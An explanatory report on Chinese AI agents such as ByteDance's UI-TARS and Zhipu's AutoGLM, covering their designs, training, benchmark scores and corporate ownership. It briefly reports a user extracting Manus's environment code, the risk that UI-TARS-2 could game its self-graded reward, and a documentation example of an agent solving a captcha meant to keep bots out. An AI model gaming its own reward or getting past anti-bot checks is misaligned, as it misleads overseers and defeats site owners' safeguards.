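# Chinese general-purpose AI agents other than Manus: timing, openness, autonomy and reliance on Western models

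## The products and the kinds of agent

A general-purpose AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps and acts through software tools or a screen, across many kinds of task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer such agents, and so do several Chinese companies. Manus, which launched in March 2025, got much of the early attention abroad. Six other product families are similar: ByteDance's UI-TARS, Zhipu's AutoGLM, Moonshot's Kimi agents, MiniMax Agent, Alibaba's Qwen agents and Genspark. Former executives of Baidu, the Chinese search firm, founded the Californian company that makes Genspark. The agents' tasks range from ordering dinner on a phone to building a website or slide deck over tens of minutes.

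### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot asked for a restaurant might list names and opening hours, while an agent can also make the booking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, used this difference to decide which systems to include. A system had to work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into parts, change something in the world, and handle new and loosely worded tasks. In practice, the survey looked for write access to a computer and at least three tool calls made without step-by-step instructions. A tool call is a request by the model to outside software, such as a web search or a file edit.

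Suppose a user asks a phone agent to book a table for two on Friday at seven. The agent works in a loop of observing, deciding, acting and checking. To observe, the software around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the request and a record of the steps so far. The model chooses one action and writes it as a short command, such as one to open the restaurant app. The software executes the command on the phone and takes a new screenshot. The model then checks whether the app is open or an advertisement has covered the screen, and this check also serves as the observation for the next round.

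A restaurant booking might take a dozen rounds, with steps such as tapping the search box, typing the restaurant's name, choosing Friday, scrolling to seven o'clock and confirming. Alibaba's phone agent has ten simple commands, including click, swipe, type, wait, answer and terminate, according to the AI Agent Index's *Mobile-Agent* entry. Zhipu's agent, which can run on a rented computer in the cloud, lets the user take over the screen to enter a password and requires the user's input for payments, according to the AI Agent Index's *AutoGLM* entry.

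Checking matters because errors compound. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and nothing catches the failures, a 20-step task succeeds only about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). If seven o'clock is full, no confirmation page will appear after the last tap. A good agent then tries half past seven or asks the user, rather than reporting a booking that does not exist.

### Model and harness

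The loop needs two pieces of software, an agent model and a harness. The agent model is the trained neural network that picks the next action. It only produces output such as "click here" or "run this search", so it can't make a booking, for example, without a harness to carry out the steps. The harness is all the code around the model, which takes the screenshots, executes the commands, stores the memory, enforces permissions and handles errors.

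An agent's model and the harness around it are easy to confuse because companies sell them under one name. Soon after Manus launched, a user asked the agent for the code of its working environment and got it. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reports that the code revealed 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program for steering a web browser, around a model that another company had trained. Manus's chief scientist, Yichao Ji, confirmed the basic architecture and added that the harness splits the work among several agents. Users talk only to an executor agent, which can't see what the planner agent or the knowledge agent is doing. Ji said this reduces the amount of text each agent has to process.

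A benchmark score for a bare model is therefore an imperfect guide to a product. Staufer and colleagues argue that the behaviour that matters for safety depends on planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model. The split also matters commercially, because a company can give away its model and keep its harness private, or build a harness and rent another company's model.

### Three designs

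The six families differ mainly in what their developers trained. Some developers trained a model to operate a screen, and others trained one to call tools inside a virtual computer. Genspark built a harness that coordinates models from other companies.

A screen agent works as in the booking example. Papers call it a GUI agent, after "graphical user interface". Its advantage is that it can use any app that a person can use by looking and tapping, even if the app's owner has not built a connection for outside software. But it is slow, because it acts one tap at a time, and it depends on reading the screen correctly.

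This group includes UI-TARS, developed by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok and its domestic counterpart Douyin. ByteDance trains its own models. *ByteDance and OpenAI Race to Develop AI Agents* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes the January 2025 release as a single seven-billion-parameter model that combines vision, language, task planning and memory. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and seven billion is small compared with leading models. ByteDance has also published a harness, Agent TARS.

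AutoGLM is also a screen agent. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, makes it and trains the GLM models it runs on. The company's formal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (Knowledge Atlas, *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*). The phone version reads the display and imitates taps, swipes and typing to order food or book flights. TechNode (2025) reported that it could handle core tasks in more than 50 popular Chinese apps, including WeChat, Taobao and Meituan. AutoGLM overlaps somewhat with the tool-calling design, because its 2025 product for web tasks paired a vision model with GLM-4.5, a general model with reasoning and coding abilities.

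A tool-calling agent follows the same loop but works mostly with text. Its developer gives it a virtual computer, a simulated machine on a server, with a file system, a browser and a terminal for typed commands. The model writes a command, reads the output and writes the next one. This suits office work, because a single command can reshape a spreadsheet with hundreds of thousands of rows, which would be impractical by clicking. It suits the restaurant booking less well, unless the restaurant takes bookings on a website the browser can handle or through a service the agent can connect to.

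Moonshot AI, a start-up with its legal seat in Beijing, trains the Kimi models behind its agents itself. It trained OK Computer, an agent mode released in September 2025, with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. According to the AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* entry, the training covered more than 20 tools, including the browser, the terminal and image generation. Newer Kimi models can also operate a screen. Moonshot is still private. According to the Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*, it was last valued at about $50 billion and is expected to list in Hong Kong in early 2027.

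MiniMax Agent works in much the same way. MiniMax, which is based in Shanghai, trains its own models, and the agent ran on its M2 model in late 2025. The agent runs commands on virtual machines and connects to outside services such as Google Maps, GitHub and Slack, according to the AI Agent Index's *MiniMax Agent* entry. It also divides long jobs among sub-agents, which are model instances that each get one part of the task from a coordinating model, the orchestrator. The orchestrator and sub-agents all use MiniMax's own models.

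Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group that trains the Qwen models, is the hardest to classify because it has worked on agents of both kinds. Mobile-Agent is a screen agent for phones, computers, televisions and car displays, and runs on GUI-Owl, a model that Alibaba built for the purpose. The legal entity behind it is Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd., of Hangzhou. The company's research agents and the shopping and payment agent in its Qwen app are closer to the tool-calling design.

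Genspark, a company based in Palo Alto, launched its Super Agent in April 2025. Co-founder Eric Jing told VentureBeat that it combines nine large language models, more than 80 tools and over ten proprietary datasets. The engineering problem is routing, or deciding which model and tools should handle each part of a job. In one demonstration, the agent planned a five-day trip to San Diego, worked out walking distances and booked restaurants by phone in a synthetic voice, passing on allergies and seating preferences. Phoning is a third way to book a table, and it needs neither an app nor a website. Because the company ran the demonstration itself, it is evidence of what the agent could do under favourable conditions, not of how often it succeeds.

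The Index groups agents differently, by the interface a customer sees. Staufer and colleagues list AutoGLM as a chat application, alongside Kimi and MiniMax, because people start it from a chat window, and they list UI-TARS and Mobile-Agent as browser agents. Genspark is not among the 30 agents they cover. Their entries describe the agents as of the end of 2025. They compiled them from public documents without testing, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive corrections.

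### Manus as the point of comparison

Manus is closest in design to Genspark. Butterfly Effect launched Manus on 6 March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s new AI agent Manus gets global attention for its autonomous smarts* (2025). At launch it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the US company Anthropic, and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen that Manus had adapted. The company moved its headquarters from China to Singapore within months, and in December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying it, reportedly for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Earlier investors then bought Manus back. Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that Tencent, the Chinese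 internet group, had become the largest shareholder. Manus has been independent again since 1 September, and in October its parent raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The company has not disclosed its shareholdings since the split, so Tencent's present rank is uncertain.

### What "Chinese" can mean

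The word "Chinese" is ambiguous, as Manus shows. It can refer to where a company is incorporated, who founded it and where, or where the model inside its product comes from, and these often differ.

Incorporation, which looks like the cleanest test, gives different answers depending on which company in a group one checks. Staufer and colleagues class five of their 30 agents as China-incorporated, those of Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, and place Manus in the Cayman Islands. But MiniMax also has a Cayman parent, whose *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a registered office in Grand Cayman and a headquarters in China. The Index entry records only MiniMax's Shanghai operating company, so two groups with offshore parents were classed differently. Registration is also a weak guide to which government has leverage. Beijing was able to undo the sale of Manus even though the company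 was registered in the Cayman Islands and had its head office in Singapore.

Grouped by founders, Manus and Genspark both count as Chinese, though Genspark is based in California and had backers from the United States and Singapore. Some people care most about ownership, which can change quickly. When Meta bought Manus, a spokesperson promised that no Chinese ownership interests would remain (Fortune, 2025), but eight months later Chinese investors owned it again.

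An agent's model can come from a different country than the company that builds the agent. At launch, Manus was a Chinese-founded product that used an American model and a Chinese one. An American company could likewise build an agent on Qwen or Kimi, and only the model would be Chinese. For most purposes, the useful definition of "a Chinese company" is one whose main operations are in mainland China. ByteDance, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba all meet that definition, wherever their parent companies are registered, but Genspark does not.

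### Four questions

Comparisons between these agents and those of the US laboratories tend not to separate timing, openness, autonomy and reliance on Western models. Timing concerns who released a given kind of agent first, and whether "released" means a paper, a limited preview or something the public could use. Openness concerns which parts of an agent outsiders can download, run and change, and on what licence terms. Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person has to step in, which researchers grade by the user's role, from operator (L1) to observer (L5). An agent can rely on a Western model directly, by sending it requests while it works, or indirectly, if its developer trained a model on the Western model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a fully open screen agent may need constant supervision,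 and a highly autonomous product may stop working if an American supplier cuts it off.

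## UI-TARS: ByteDance's models that operate a screen

UI-TARS is a family of agent models that operate a screen, developed by Seed, ByteDance's AI research division. The name comes from a robot in the film *Interstellar*. ByteDance released three versions in January, April and September 2025. It also gives away two programs that serve as harnesses, and in December 2025 it brought the same technique to a phone.

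### One model instead of a pipeline

Many earlier screen agents were pipelines built around a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers wrote prompts telling the model how to plan, and added separate tools to find buttons and store what had happened. Many also relied on text, such as a web page's HTML, rather than on the image a user sees.

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *UI-TARS* that pipelines are brittle. Developers have to rewrite the prompts when an app changes, a fault in one part can disrupt the rest, and the underlying model rarely learns from the tasks it has attempted. Reading the code behind an interface can also require permissions the agent doesn't have.

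UI-TARS uses one model trained to do the whole job. The model receives a screenshot and the user's instruction, then writes a short thought followed by an action. Its knowledge of how to use software is stored in its parameters rather than in hand-written prompts, and the surrounding software does none of the planning.

Training data is harder to get for a single model than for a pipeline. A pipeline's developer can train the component that finds buttons separately, on pictures of buttons, but a single model needs recordings of complete tasks, with the screen, the reasoning and the action at every step. People had recorded very few of those, and most of the work behind UI-TARS went into producing them.

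At each step, the model receives all its earlier thoughts and actions but only the last five screenshots, because keeping every image would soon fill the space available for input. At step 30, it still has a record of what it did at step 3 but no longer has the screenshot.

### One click, worked through

ByteDance's instructions for developers, which RepoMind reproduces, include an example for a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen. The model outputs the thought "Click the button" and then the action click(start_box='(100,200)').

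These coordinates are not pixels. They run from 0 to 1,000 along each side of the screen, so that the model can use one scale for every device. The harness has to convert them:

- horizontal position: 100 / 1,000 × 1,920 = 192 pixels from the left
- vertical position: 200 / 1,000 × 1,080 = 216 pixels from the top

It then clicks at (192, 216). On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the same output would produce a tap at (108, 480). A harness that treated the output as pixels would click 92 pixels too far left on the desktop screen, probably on something else.

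Some icons on a screen this size are only 10 by 10 pixels. One unit on the model's horizontal scale is almost two pixels, so an answer three units off-centre misses an icon that small.

### Teaching it to see and act

ByteDance built the first UI-TARS by further training Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text made by its competitor Alibaba, on about 50 billion tokens (the word fragments and image pieces that a model processes). *UI-TARS* explains that ByteDance chose Qwen2-VL to allow a fair comparison with rival screen agents, which had used the same base. The model came in three sizes, with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the largest achieved the best-known scores.

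The first kind of training data taught the model to read a screen. ByteDance collected screenshots from websites, apps and operating systems, and used parsing software to record the type, text and position of each element. It turned this data into exercises such as describing one button, describing the whole screen or answering a question about it. Another exercise shows two consecutive screenshots and asks what changed and why, a skill an agent needs to check whether its last click worked. In one example from a design program, the preview switches from a clip to a handle, and the right answer is that the user picked a different file.

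ByteDance taught UI-TARS to click by training it on descriptions of elements paired with their positions. Suppose a "Submit" button has corners at (150, 200) and (234, 232) on the desktop screen above. Its centre is (192, 216), which gives the training answer (100, 200). Software can produce such pairs in bulk, and existing open datasets covered 14.8 million elements on web pages, 2.5 million on phones and 1.1 million on desktops.

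Recordings of whole tasks were much scarcer. The open datasets held about 145,000 of them for phones, 6,400 for the web and none for desktop computers. ByteDance had annotators make additional recordings on PCs, and these averaged about 15 steps.

Pooling this required a single set of commands. A click on Windows and a tap on Android became the same command, so practice on one device could help on another. Click, drag, scroll, type and wait work on every device. Desktops add keyboard shortcuts, double-clicks and right-clicks, and phones add long presses and the back, home and enter buttons. The model ends a run with one of two further commands, either declaring the task finished or calling the user, for instance to log in.

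Task recordings show what a person did but not why. ByteDance first filtered two public datasets down to about six million illustrated software tutorials. It then added written thoughts to the recordings in two ways. In the simpler one, it gave another model the correct action and asked for a thought leading up to it. This tends to produce thoughts that fit the action without being a reason for it. So ByteDance also had an early version of UI-TARS propose several pairs of thought and action without seeing the correct action, and kept a thought only if it had led to the right one.

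Whether the thoughts help depends on the task. On three benchmarks that resembled the training data, the model did slightly worse with thoughts than without on a single attempt, partly because it sometimes reasoned about objects that weren't on the screen. Thoughts improved results when the researchers drew 16 or 64 answers and kept the best, but that is little use when an agent has to choose one action immediately. The more relevant test is AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks for which the model had no matching training data, where thoughts clearly helped on a single attempt.

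### Learning from its own mistakes

Careful annotators make few errors, so a model trained on their recordings has few examples of how to recover from one and may click a dead button over and over. ByteDance therefore ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual PCs and collected its attempts. Simple rules removed attempts with obvious faults, such as actions that changed nothing, and another model scored the rest. People then reviewed some of the remaining attempts and cut each one off at its first error. ByteDance retrained UI-TARS on what was left and repeated the process several times.

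Annotators also made use of the agent's errors. For example, if the agent was supposed to bookmark a page but closed it by mistake, they would write two corrections. The first goes back to the moment before the error and supplies the right click. The second starts after the page has closed, and supplies a thought acknowledging the mistake and an action that reopens the page.

ByteDance then used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here each pair consists of a corrected action a′ and the mistaken action a in the same situation. If r is a rating of each action, the method takes the probability that a′ is the better one to be

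P(a′ over a) = e^r(a′) / (e^r(a′) + e^r(a)).

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for the corrected action gives about 73%. An action's rating depends on how much more likely the model is to choose it than a copy saved before this stage, so no separate model has to supply the ratings. Training raises the probability for the corrected actions, which moves the model away from its old errors. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, this stage raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 18.8% to 22.7%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 17.7% to 18.7%.

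### The first results

An OSWorld score is hard to interpret without the step limit, because an agent with more steps has more chances to recover from mistakes. With at most 15 steps per task, UI-TARS scored 22.7% and Anthropic's Claude 14.9%. With 50 steps, the scores were 24.6% and 22.0%. The gap at 50 steps is about ten tasks out of 369, so the main advantage of UI-TARS was that it needed fewer steps to reach a similar score. Both agents failed at least three-quarters of the tasks.

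On AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks, UI-TARS scored 46.6% against 34.5% for GPT-4o. That comparison is a bit generous to UI-TARS, a specialist model, because GPT-4o is a general model and was working alone. GPT-4o reached 44.8% when paired with Aria-UI, a separate model for locating buttons, so on phones UI-TARS had barely overtaken the pipelines it was supposed to replace. The case for a single model was stronger on the desktop, where the best GPT-4o pipeline in the comparison scored 17.0%.

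### UI-TARS-1.5

The next version came out on 17 April 2025. ByteDance Seed (2025) credited the model's progress mainly to reinforcement learning and tested it on games as well as office tasks. The model could take up to 1,000 steps in each of 14 browser games. It also located small elements much better, scoring 61.6% on a test with high-resolution professional software, where Claude scored 27.7%.

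According to ByteDance's model card, *UI TARS 1.5 7B*, the full UI-TARS-1.5 model scored 42.5% on OSWorld with 100 steps, compared with 36.4% for the model behind OpenAI's Operator agent and 28% for Claude 3.7. The version people could download, with 7 billion parameters, scored 27.5%, 15 points below the full model. That was still better than the January model with ten times as many parameters, though that model was tested with a lower step limit.

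### UI-TARS-2 and training on whole tasks

In September 2025, the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* described a larger successor built on ByteDance's own Seed-thinking-1.6 instead of Alibaba's Qwen, which ByteDance had used before. The new base model has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time.

The main addition was multi-turn reinforcement learning. Imitating a recording teaches the model one action at a time, whereas in multi-turn training it attempts an entire task and gets a reward that depends mostly on the final result. ByteDance needed a great many tasks for this, and some way of marking them. It used three kinds:

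- Research puzzles. Software took facts from sources such as Wikipedia and made them vaguer, so that the model had to combine several clues. GPT-4o compared the answers with the correct ones, which means that an American model graded part of the training.
- Errands on 690 websites. These had no answer key, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged each attempt from the written history and the last five screenshots.
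- Browser games. A script read the score directly.

A model that marks its own work could learn to cheat. ByteDance checked the judge against 300 runs that people had labelled, and it got an F1 score of 83.8, a measure that combines missed successes with false ones. The judge passed too many failed runs, but ByteDance found no substantial sign that the model had learned to exploit this. ByteDance suggests that even failed runs contain many correct steps that deserve a reward, which is a plausible guess about why the training worked.

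Long tasks also make it hard to tell which of many actions earned the reward. A second network, the value model, predicts during the run how well it will turn out, and the training method credits actions that do better than predicted. A setting called λ controls how far back this credit extends. ByteDance set λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l), where l is the length of the run in tokens. Credit then fades over roughly 50 tokens in a run of 1,000 and over 500 in a run of 10,000, so early actions are not disadvantaged in long tasks.

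ByteDance trained separate copies of the model for browsing, general web tasks, games and work with other tools, because training on everything at once was unstable and expensive. It then merged the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters, which works because they all started from the same model. The merged model did almost as well in each area as the copy trained for it.

Reinforcement learning raised the OSWorld score from 43.0% to 47.5% and the AndroidWorld score from 64.6% to 73.3%. The training tasks were mostly in a browser, so these gains on desktops and phones suggest that skills learned there carry over. On 15 games, the average rose from 44% to 60% of the human score. These gains probably understate the contribution of reinforcement learning, because the starting model had already learned from runs by earlier reinforcement-trained versions. In the same table, Claude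 4 Sonnet scored 43.9% on OSWorld and OpenAI's newer computer-use model 42.9%.

UI-TARS-2 can also use a terminal, files and outside tools. On the English questions in BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, it answered 7.0% correctly using only the screen and 29.6% with the extra tools. This gain shows why ByteDance, which had built one of the best-known pure screen agents, moved part of the way towards the tool-calling design.

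The model was still slow. Each round took 4.0 seconds on average, so a task with 50 rounds took more than three minutes. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision cut the average to 2.5 seconds per round but lowered the OSWorld score by about three points.

### Where ByteDance stands now

These scores are out of date. An April 2026 listing, gentic.news' *UI-TARS-2*, puts the model at 53.1% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark, with up to 100 steps. Holo3, from the French company H Company, had the top score in that listing at 80.4%, and human experts scored 72.4%. The 53.1% isn't evidence that UI-TARS-2 had improved since September, because the benchmark had changed.

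It's also a poor guide to what ByteDance can do today, since the company has also put its agent work into its general models. In February 2026 it released Doubao 2.0, which it described as built for the "agent era". According to The Straits Times' *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'*, ByteDance claimed that the top version matched GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on complex reasoning and multi-step tasks at about a tenth of the cost. That claim does not cover screen control specifically. But the *Model Selection Guide* for Midscene, a tool for automating user interfaces, names ByteDance's Doubao Seed models first among those it supports and puts UI-TARS in a short list of "other compatible models". ByteDance's best screen agent today is therefore probably a Seed model rather than UI-TARS-2.

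### UI-TARS Desktop and Agent TARS

UI-TARS Desktop, one of two free ByteDance programs with confusingly similar names, operates the user's own computer or browser with a UI-TARS model or one of ByteDance's Seed models. A user can ask it to turn on autosave in the code editor VS Code, for example, and it works through the settings with the mouse and keyboard. In June 2025 ByteDance added free operation of a remote computer or browser, according to Ecosyste.ms' *The Open-Source Multimodal AI Agent Stack*, which reproduces the project's description. ByteDance also promises "fully local processing" in that description, but this is possible only if the model runs on the user's machine, because a hosted model has to receive the screenshots. A later release added support for UI-TARS-2.

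Agent TARS, which ByteDance first published in March 2025, is closer to a general harness. It began as a browser agent for Macs and now runs from the command line or a web page. It can connect to outside tools and operate a browser by sight, through the page's underlying structure, or both. In one example from its documentation, the model fills in a captcha, a test to keep bots out, and then clicks the "Check" button at coordinates (339, 607).

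Agent TARS did not depend on ByteDance's own models at first. For a few months, the company recommended an American model, Anthropic's Claude. The preview worked best with Claude, which the developers called the best temporary option, while support for OpenAI's models was unstable, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance launches Agent TARS an open source AI automation agent*.

That changed as ByteDance's models improved. By the beta release in June 2025, Agent TARS's *Quick Start* listed three models:

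| Model | Developer | Text, images and tool calls | Locating things on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL | ByteDance | supported | supported |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | supported | unfinished |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | supported | unfinished |

By then, the Western models Claude and GPT-4o were optional, and users could replace either with a single command. ByteDance's model had become the only one with full support for clicking based on the screen image.

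### The Doubao phone

Doubao is ByteDance's chatbot and the most widely used AI app in China, with 155 million weekly users in late 2025. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of a Doubao assistant that could operate a phone. The preview ran on the M153, a phone from Nubia, a brand of the Chinese manufacturer ZTE.

ByteDance needed a phone maker as a partner because Android doesn't let an ordinary app freely tap buttons inside another app. The Doubao assistant had a system-level permission, INJECT_EVENTS, that let it send simulated taps to any app once the user had agreed. Manufacturers reserve this permission for software they build into the phone.

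The companies behind large apps resisted within days. Users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged them out when the assistant operated it, and ByteDance switched off that function. It then restricted the assistant in banking and payment apps and in some games. The app companies had a security reason to object, since an agent's simulated taps look much like a fraudulent bot's. They also stood to lose advertising views from users who no longer opened their apps.

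ByteDance released a consumer version of its phone assistant on 14 September 2026, and Nubia launched a new phone that includes it, the NaviX Ultra, two days later. The assistant can now search photos, messages and notes on the phone, and a fingerprint sensor in its activation key confirms the user's identity. In ByteDance's examples, it copies the instructions for a medical check-up into a note, or orders a taxi with an extra stop and sends the number plate to a colleague. 智东西's *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026) reports that ByteDance set graded limits on what the agent may do. The company also admitted that screen control, cooperation between apps and reliability still need work.

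The function that caused the trouble is still in beta. It now combines simulated taps with "supported tools", according to Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that the assistant enhanced existing smartphones but was not enough to reshape the industry. Better clicking alone won't change that if the apps people use most can still block the agent.

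## AutoGLM: Zhipu's phone and browser agent

Zhipu's AutoGLM agent was operating Chinese phone apps more than a year before ByteDance's phone assistant appeared. It first ran on the user's own phone and in a browser. In 2025 Zhipu moved it to a rented phone in the cloud, then published an open version that works on the user's phone again.

### The first release

Zhipu released AutoGLM within days of Anthropic's first computer-use preview. The AutoGLM team's history of the project dates the release to 25 October 2024, while the project page gives 28 October. Work had begun in April 2023 with a system that could perform only basic actions, such as tapping and swiping, and often got stuck in loops.

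At launch, anyone could install a browser plugin that handled some web tasks, but the Android app was open only to invited testers. The app worked through Android's accessibility service, a feature for people with disabilities that lets one app read and operate another. In November 2024 AutoGLM sent a "red packet", a digital gift of money, by tapping through the payment screens.

### Separating the plan from the click

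UI-TARS uses one model both to choose an action and to find the right spot on the screen. *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) splits these jobs between a planner and a grounder. To click the Submit button on a Reddit page, for example, a single model would have to output the coordinates (823, 684). AutoGLM's planner instead describes the target as "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right", and the grounder turns that description into coordinates.

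Liu and colleagues had found that models of the time were better at planning than at pointing, and that most errors came from picking the wrong element. Training data for pointing was also easier to find. To test separating the two skills, they kept the planner the same and changed only what did the pointing. On 165 web tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 18.2% of the time on its own and 27.3% with Zhipu's grounder doing the pointing. An older GPT-4 model with vision went from 18.8% to 36.4%.

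But Zhipu couldn't train OpenAI's models to plan better, so it trained its own planner from GLM-4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. After training on about 1,000 demonstrations, the model completed 22.4% of the same web tasks, but the researchers then ran out of both demonstrations and tasks.

WebRL addresses this by making new tasks out of the planner's failures. If the planner failed to find the cheapest chair in a shop and put it in the basket, an easier variant might be just to sort the chairs by price. WebRL also writes harder variants. A second model, the critic, filters the variants, and those that pass become the next round of practice, so the tasks get harder as the planner improves. To keep the planner from losing old skills as it learns new ones, WebRL limits how much each round can change it and mixes in some of its earlier attempts.

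These were the results in 2024:

| Test | AutoGLM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 165 tasks on simulated websites | 55.2% | 18.2% |
| 200 bookings on the restaurant site OpenTable | 96.2% | 62.6% |
| AndroidLab, 138 phone tasks | 36.2% | 31.2% |
| Common tasks in seven Chinese phone apps | 89.7% | not tested |

The web results are impressive, but Zhipu had trained AutoGLM in those environments, while GPT-4o was a general model. On AndroidLab, AutoGLM's lead is seven tasks. The 89.7% figure is hard to compare with other results because Zhipu chose the tasks and people judged the outcomes. The tasks were everyday requests, such as ordering a coconut latte with half the sugar or checking on a parcel, but they were run on physical phones with live apps.

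### Rumination

On 31 March 2025 Zhipu released a preview of AutoGLM Rumination, an agent that searched and browsed the web, revised its reasoning as it went and wrote a report. Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches AutoGLM Rumination* describes a demonstration in which the agent browsed for several minutes and then summarised the technology announcements and discussions at the Zhongguancun Forum, a conference in Beijing.

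Rumination ran on two Zhipu models, a reasoning model and a general-purpose one. It was free, while Manus, launched weeks earlier, cost up to $199 a month, according to Fidelity's *China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race*. Rumination did not yet have its own computer, but Zhipu promised a virtual machine within weeks, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI launches free AI agent as China's tech race heats up* (2025).

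### Practising on thousands of virtual devices

In 2025, researchers at Zhipu and Tsinghua University, where the company originated, published three training methods that went into AutoGLM. All three use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which is slow because a phone task can need dozens of rounds, with a wait for the app each time, whereas a maths problem needs one answer from the model.

If a task takes 30 rounds of five seconds each, eight attempts at each of 2,000 tasks would take one virtual phone 28 days, but 1,000 virtual phones only 40 minutes. Virtual devices are also easy to reset, so every attempt can start from the same state.

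MobileRL is the method for phones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, ran more than 1,000 virtual Android environments at once. They started from a standard method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in which the model tries the same task several times and each attempt gets a rating relative to the others:

rating = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, there is no success to compare them with, and the computing time is wasted.

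MobileRL makes three changes to GRPO. It cuts back on tasks that the model has failed at every attempt for two rounds of training, and later drops them for good. It saves rare successes on hard tasks and trains on them again. And it favours short solutions by giving a successful attempt of T steps the reward

1 − α × (T − T_min) / T,

where T_min is the length of the shortest success and α sets the size of the penalty. With α at 0.5, an attempt that took twice as long as the shortest one would get 0.75 instead of 1.

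The resulting nine-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on AndroidWorld, compared with 64.2% for UI-TARS-1.5. Training it to imitate demonstrations, with written reasoning added, had brought it to 66.2%, and reinforcement learning added the other 14 points. The reinforcement learning tasks included AndroidWorld's own training set but not AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks. The model's score on AndroidControl fell from 77.5% to 73.9%, so some of the gain on AndroidWorld may be specific to the apps the model practised on.

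*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent on a desktop computer choose between clicking and calling a function. With a function, the agent can insert a spreadsheet column in one command instead of finding the right menu. The researchers had a language model write such functions for common Ubuntu programs, test them and fix the ones that failed. They collected the agent's first demonstrations from closed-source models because paying people to record enough of them would have cost too much.

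In long training runs, models often settle into a few habits and stop trying anything new. To address this, the team developed Entropulse, which pauses the reinforcement learning, trains the model to imitate a varied selection of its own past successes, and then resumes the reinforcement learning.

With ComputerRL, AutoGLM scored 48.9% on OSWorld, about six points more than OpenAI's computer-use model and UI-TARS-1.5. A version built on GLM-4-9B, which can't process images, scored 48.1%. So the lead probably comes more from the functions and text descriptions of the screen than from better vision.

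*AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train agents more efficiently and on many kinds of task. In ordinary training, processors that finish short attempts sit idle until the longest attempt ends. AgentRL uses one group of processors to generate attempts and another to update the model, so neither group waits for the other. It also rescales the ratings separately for each kind of task, which stops one kind from dominating the training.

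AgentRL's main result was that one model trained on five kinds of task matched five models trained on one kind each. ByteDance had found joint training unstable for UI-TARS-2 and merged separately trained copies instead. But AgentRL's tasks were text-based, including database queries and a simulated web shop, so the result doesn't show that joint training would have worked for ByteDance's screen tasks.

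### Why AutoGLM moved to the cloud

AutoGLM 2.0 came out on 20 August 2025. It gives the agent a phone and a computer on Zhipu's servers, and the user can instruct the agent from an app or a website. *Zhipu Unveils AI Agent Apps* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Xiao Liu, the technical lead, gave three reasons for running the agent in the cloud. The agent can keep working while the user is offline, it doesn't take over the user's screen, and it can in principle also take instructions from a watch or glasses.

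The other reason was safety, as the AutoGLM team did not want the agent acting recklessly on someone's real phone or in their personal WeChat account. On a cloud phone, Zhipu can replay and audit every action, and a person can step in. The agent also cannot access the photos and messages on the user's own phone.

That protects users from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't keep their data from Zhipu. Once a user logs in to a shopping app on the cloud phone, the session and everything it displays are on the company's servers. The audit trail is also more useful to Zhipu than to users, who saw only a heavily shortened list of steps when the AI Agent Index examined the product in late 2025. The Index rated AutoGLM's autonomy L4, with the user as approver, and found no published safety tests.

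### Why Zhipu opened the phone agent

On 8 December 2025 Zhipu released Open-AutoGLM, which consists of a nine-billion-parameter model, AutoGLM-Phone-9B, and the harness to run it, both under permissive licences. The company gave three reasons for the release. It did not want phone control to remain with a few manufacturers, who could decide what other developers may build. It wanted chats, payments and photo albums to stay with their owners rather than "in our hands". It also hoped others would reuse its work in phones, research and hobby projects.

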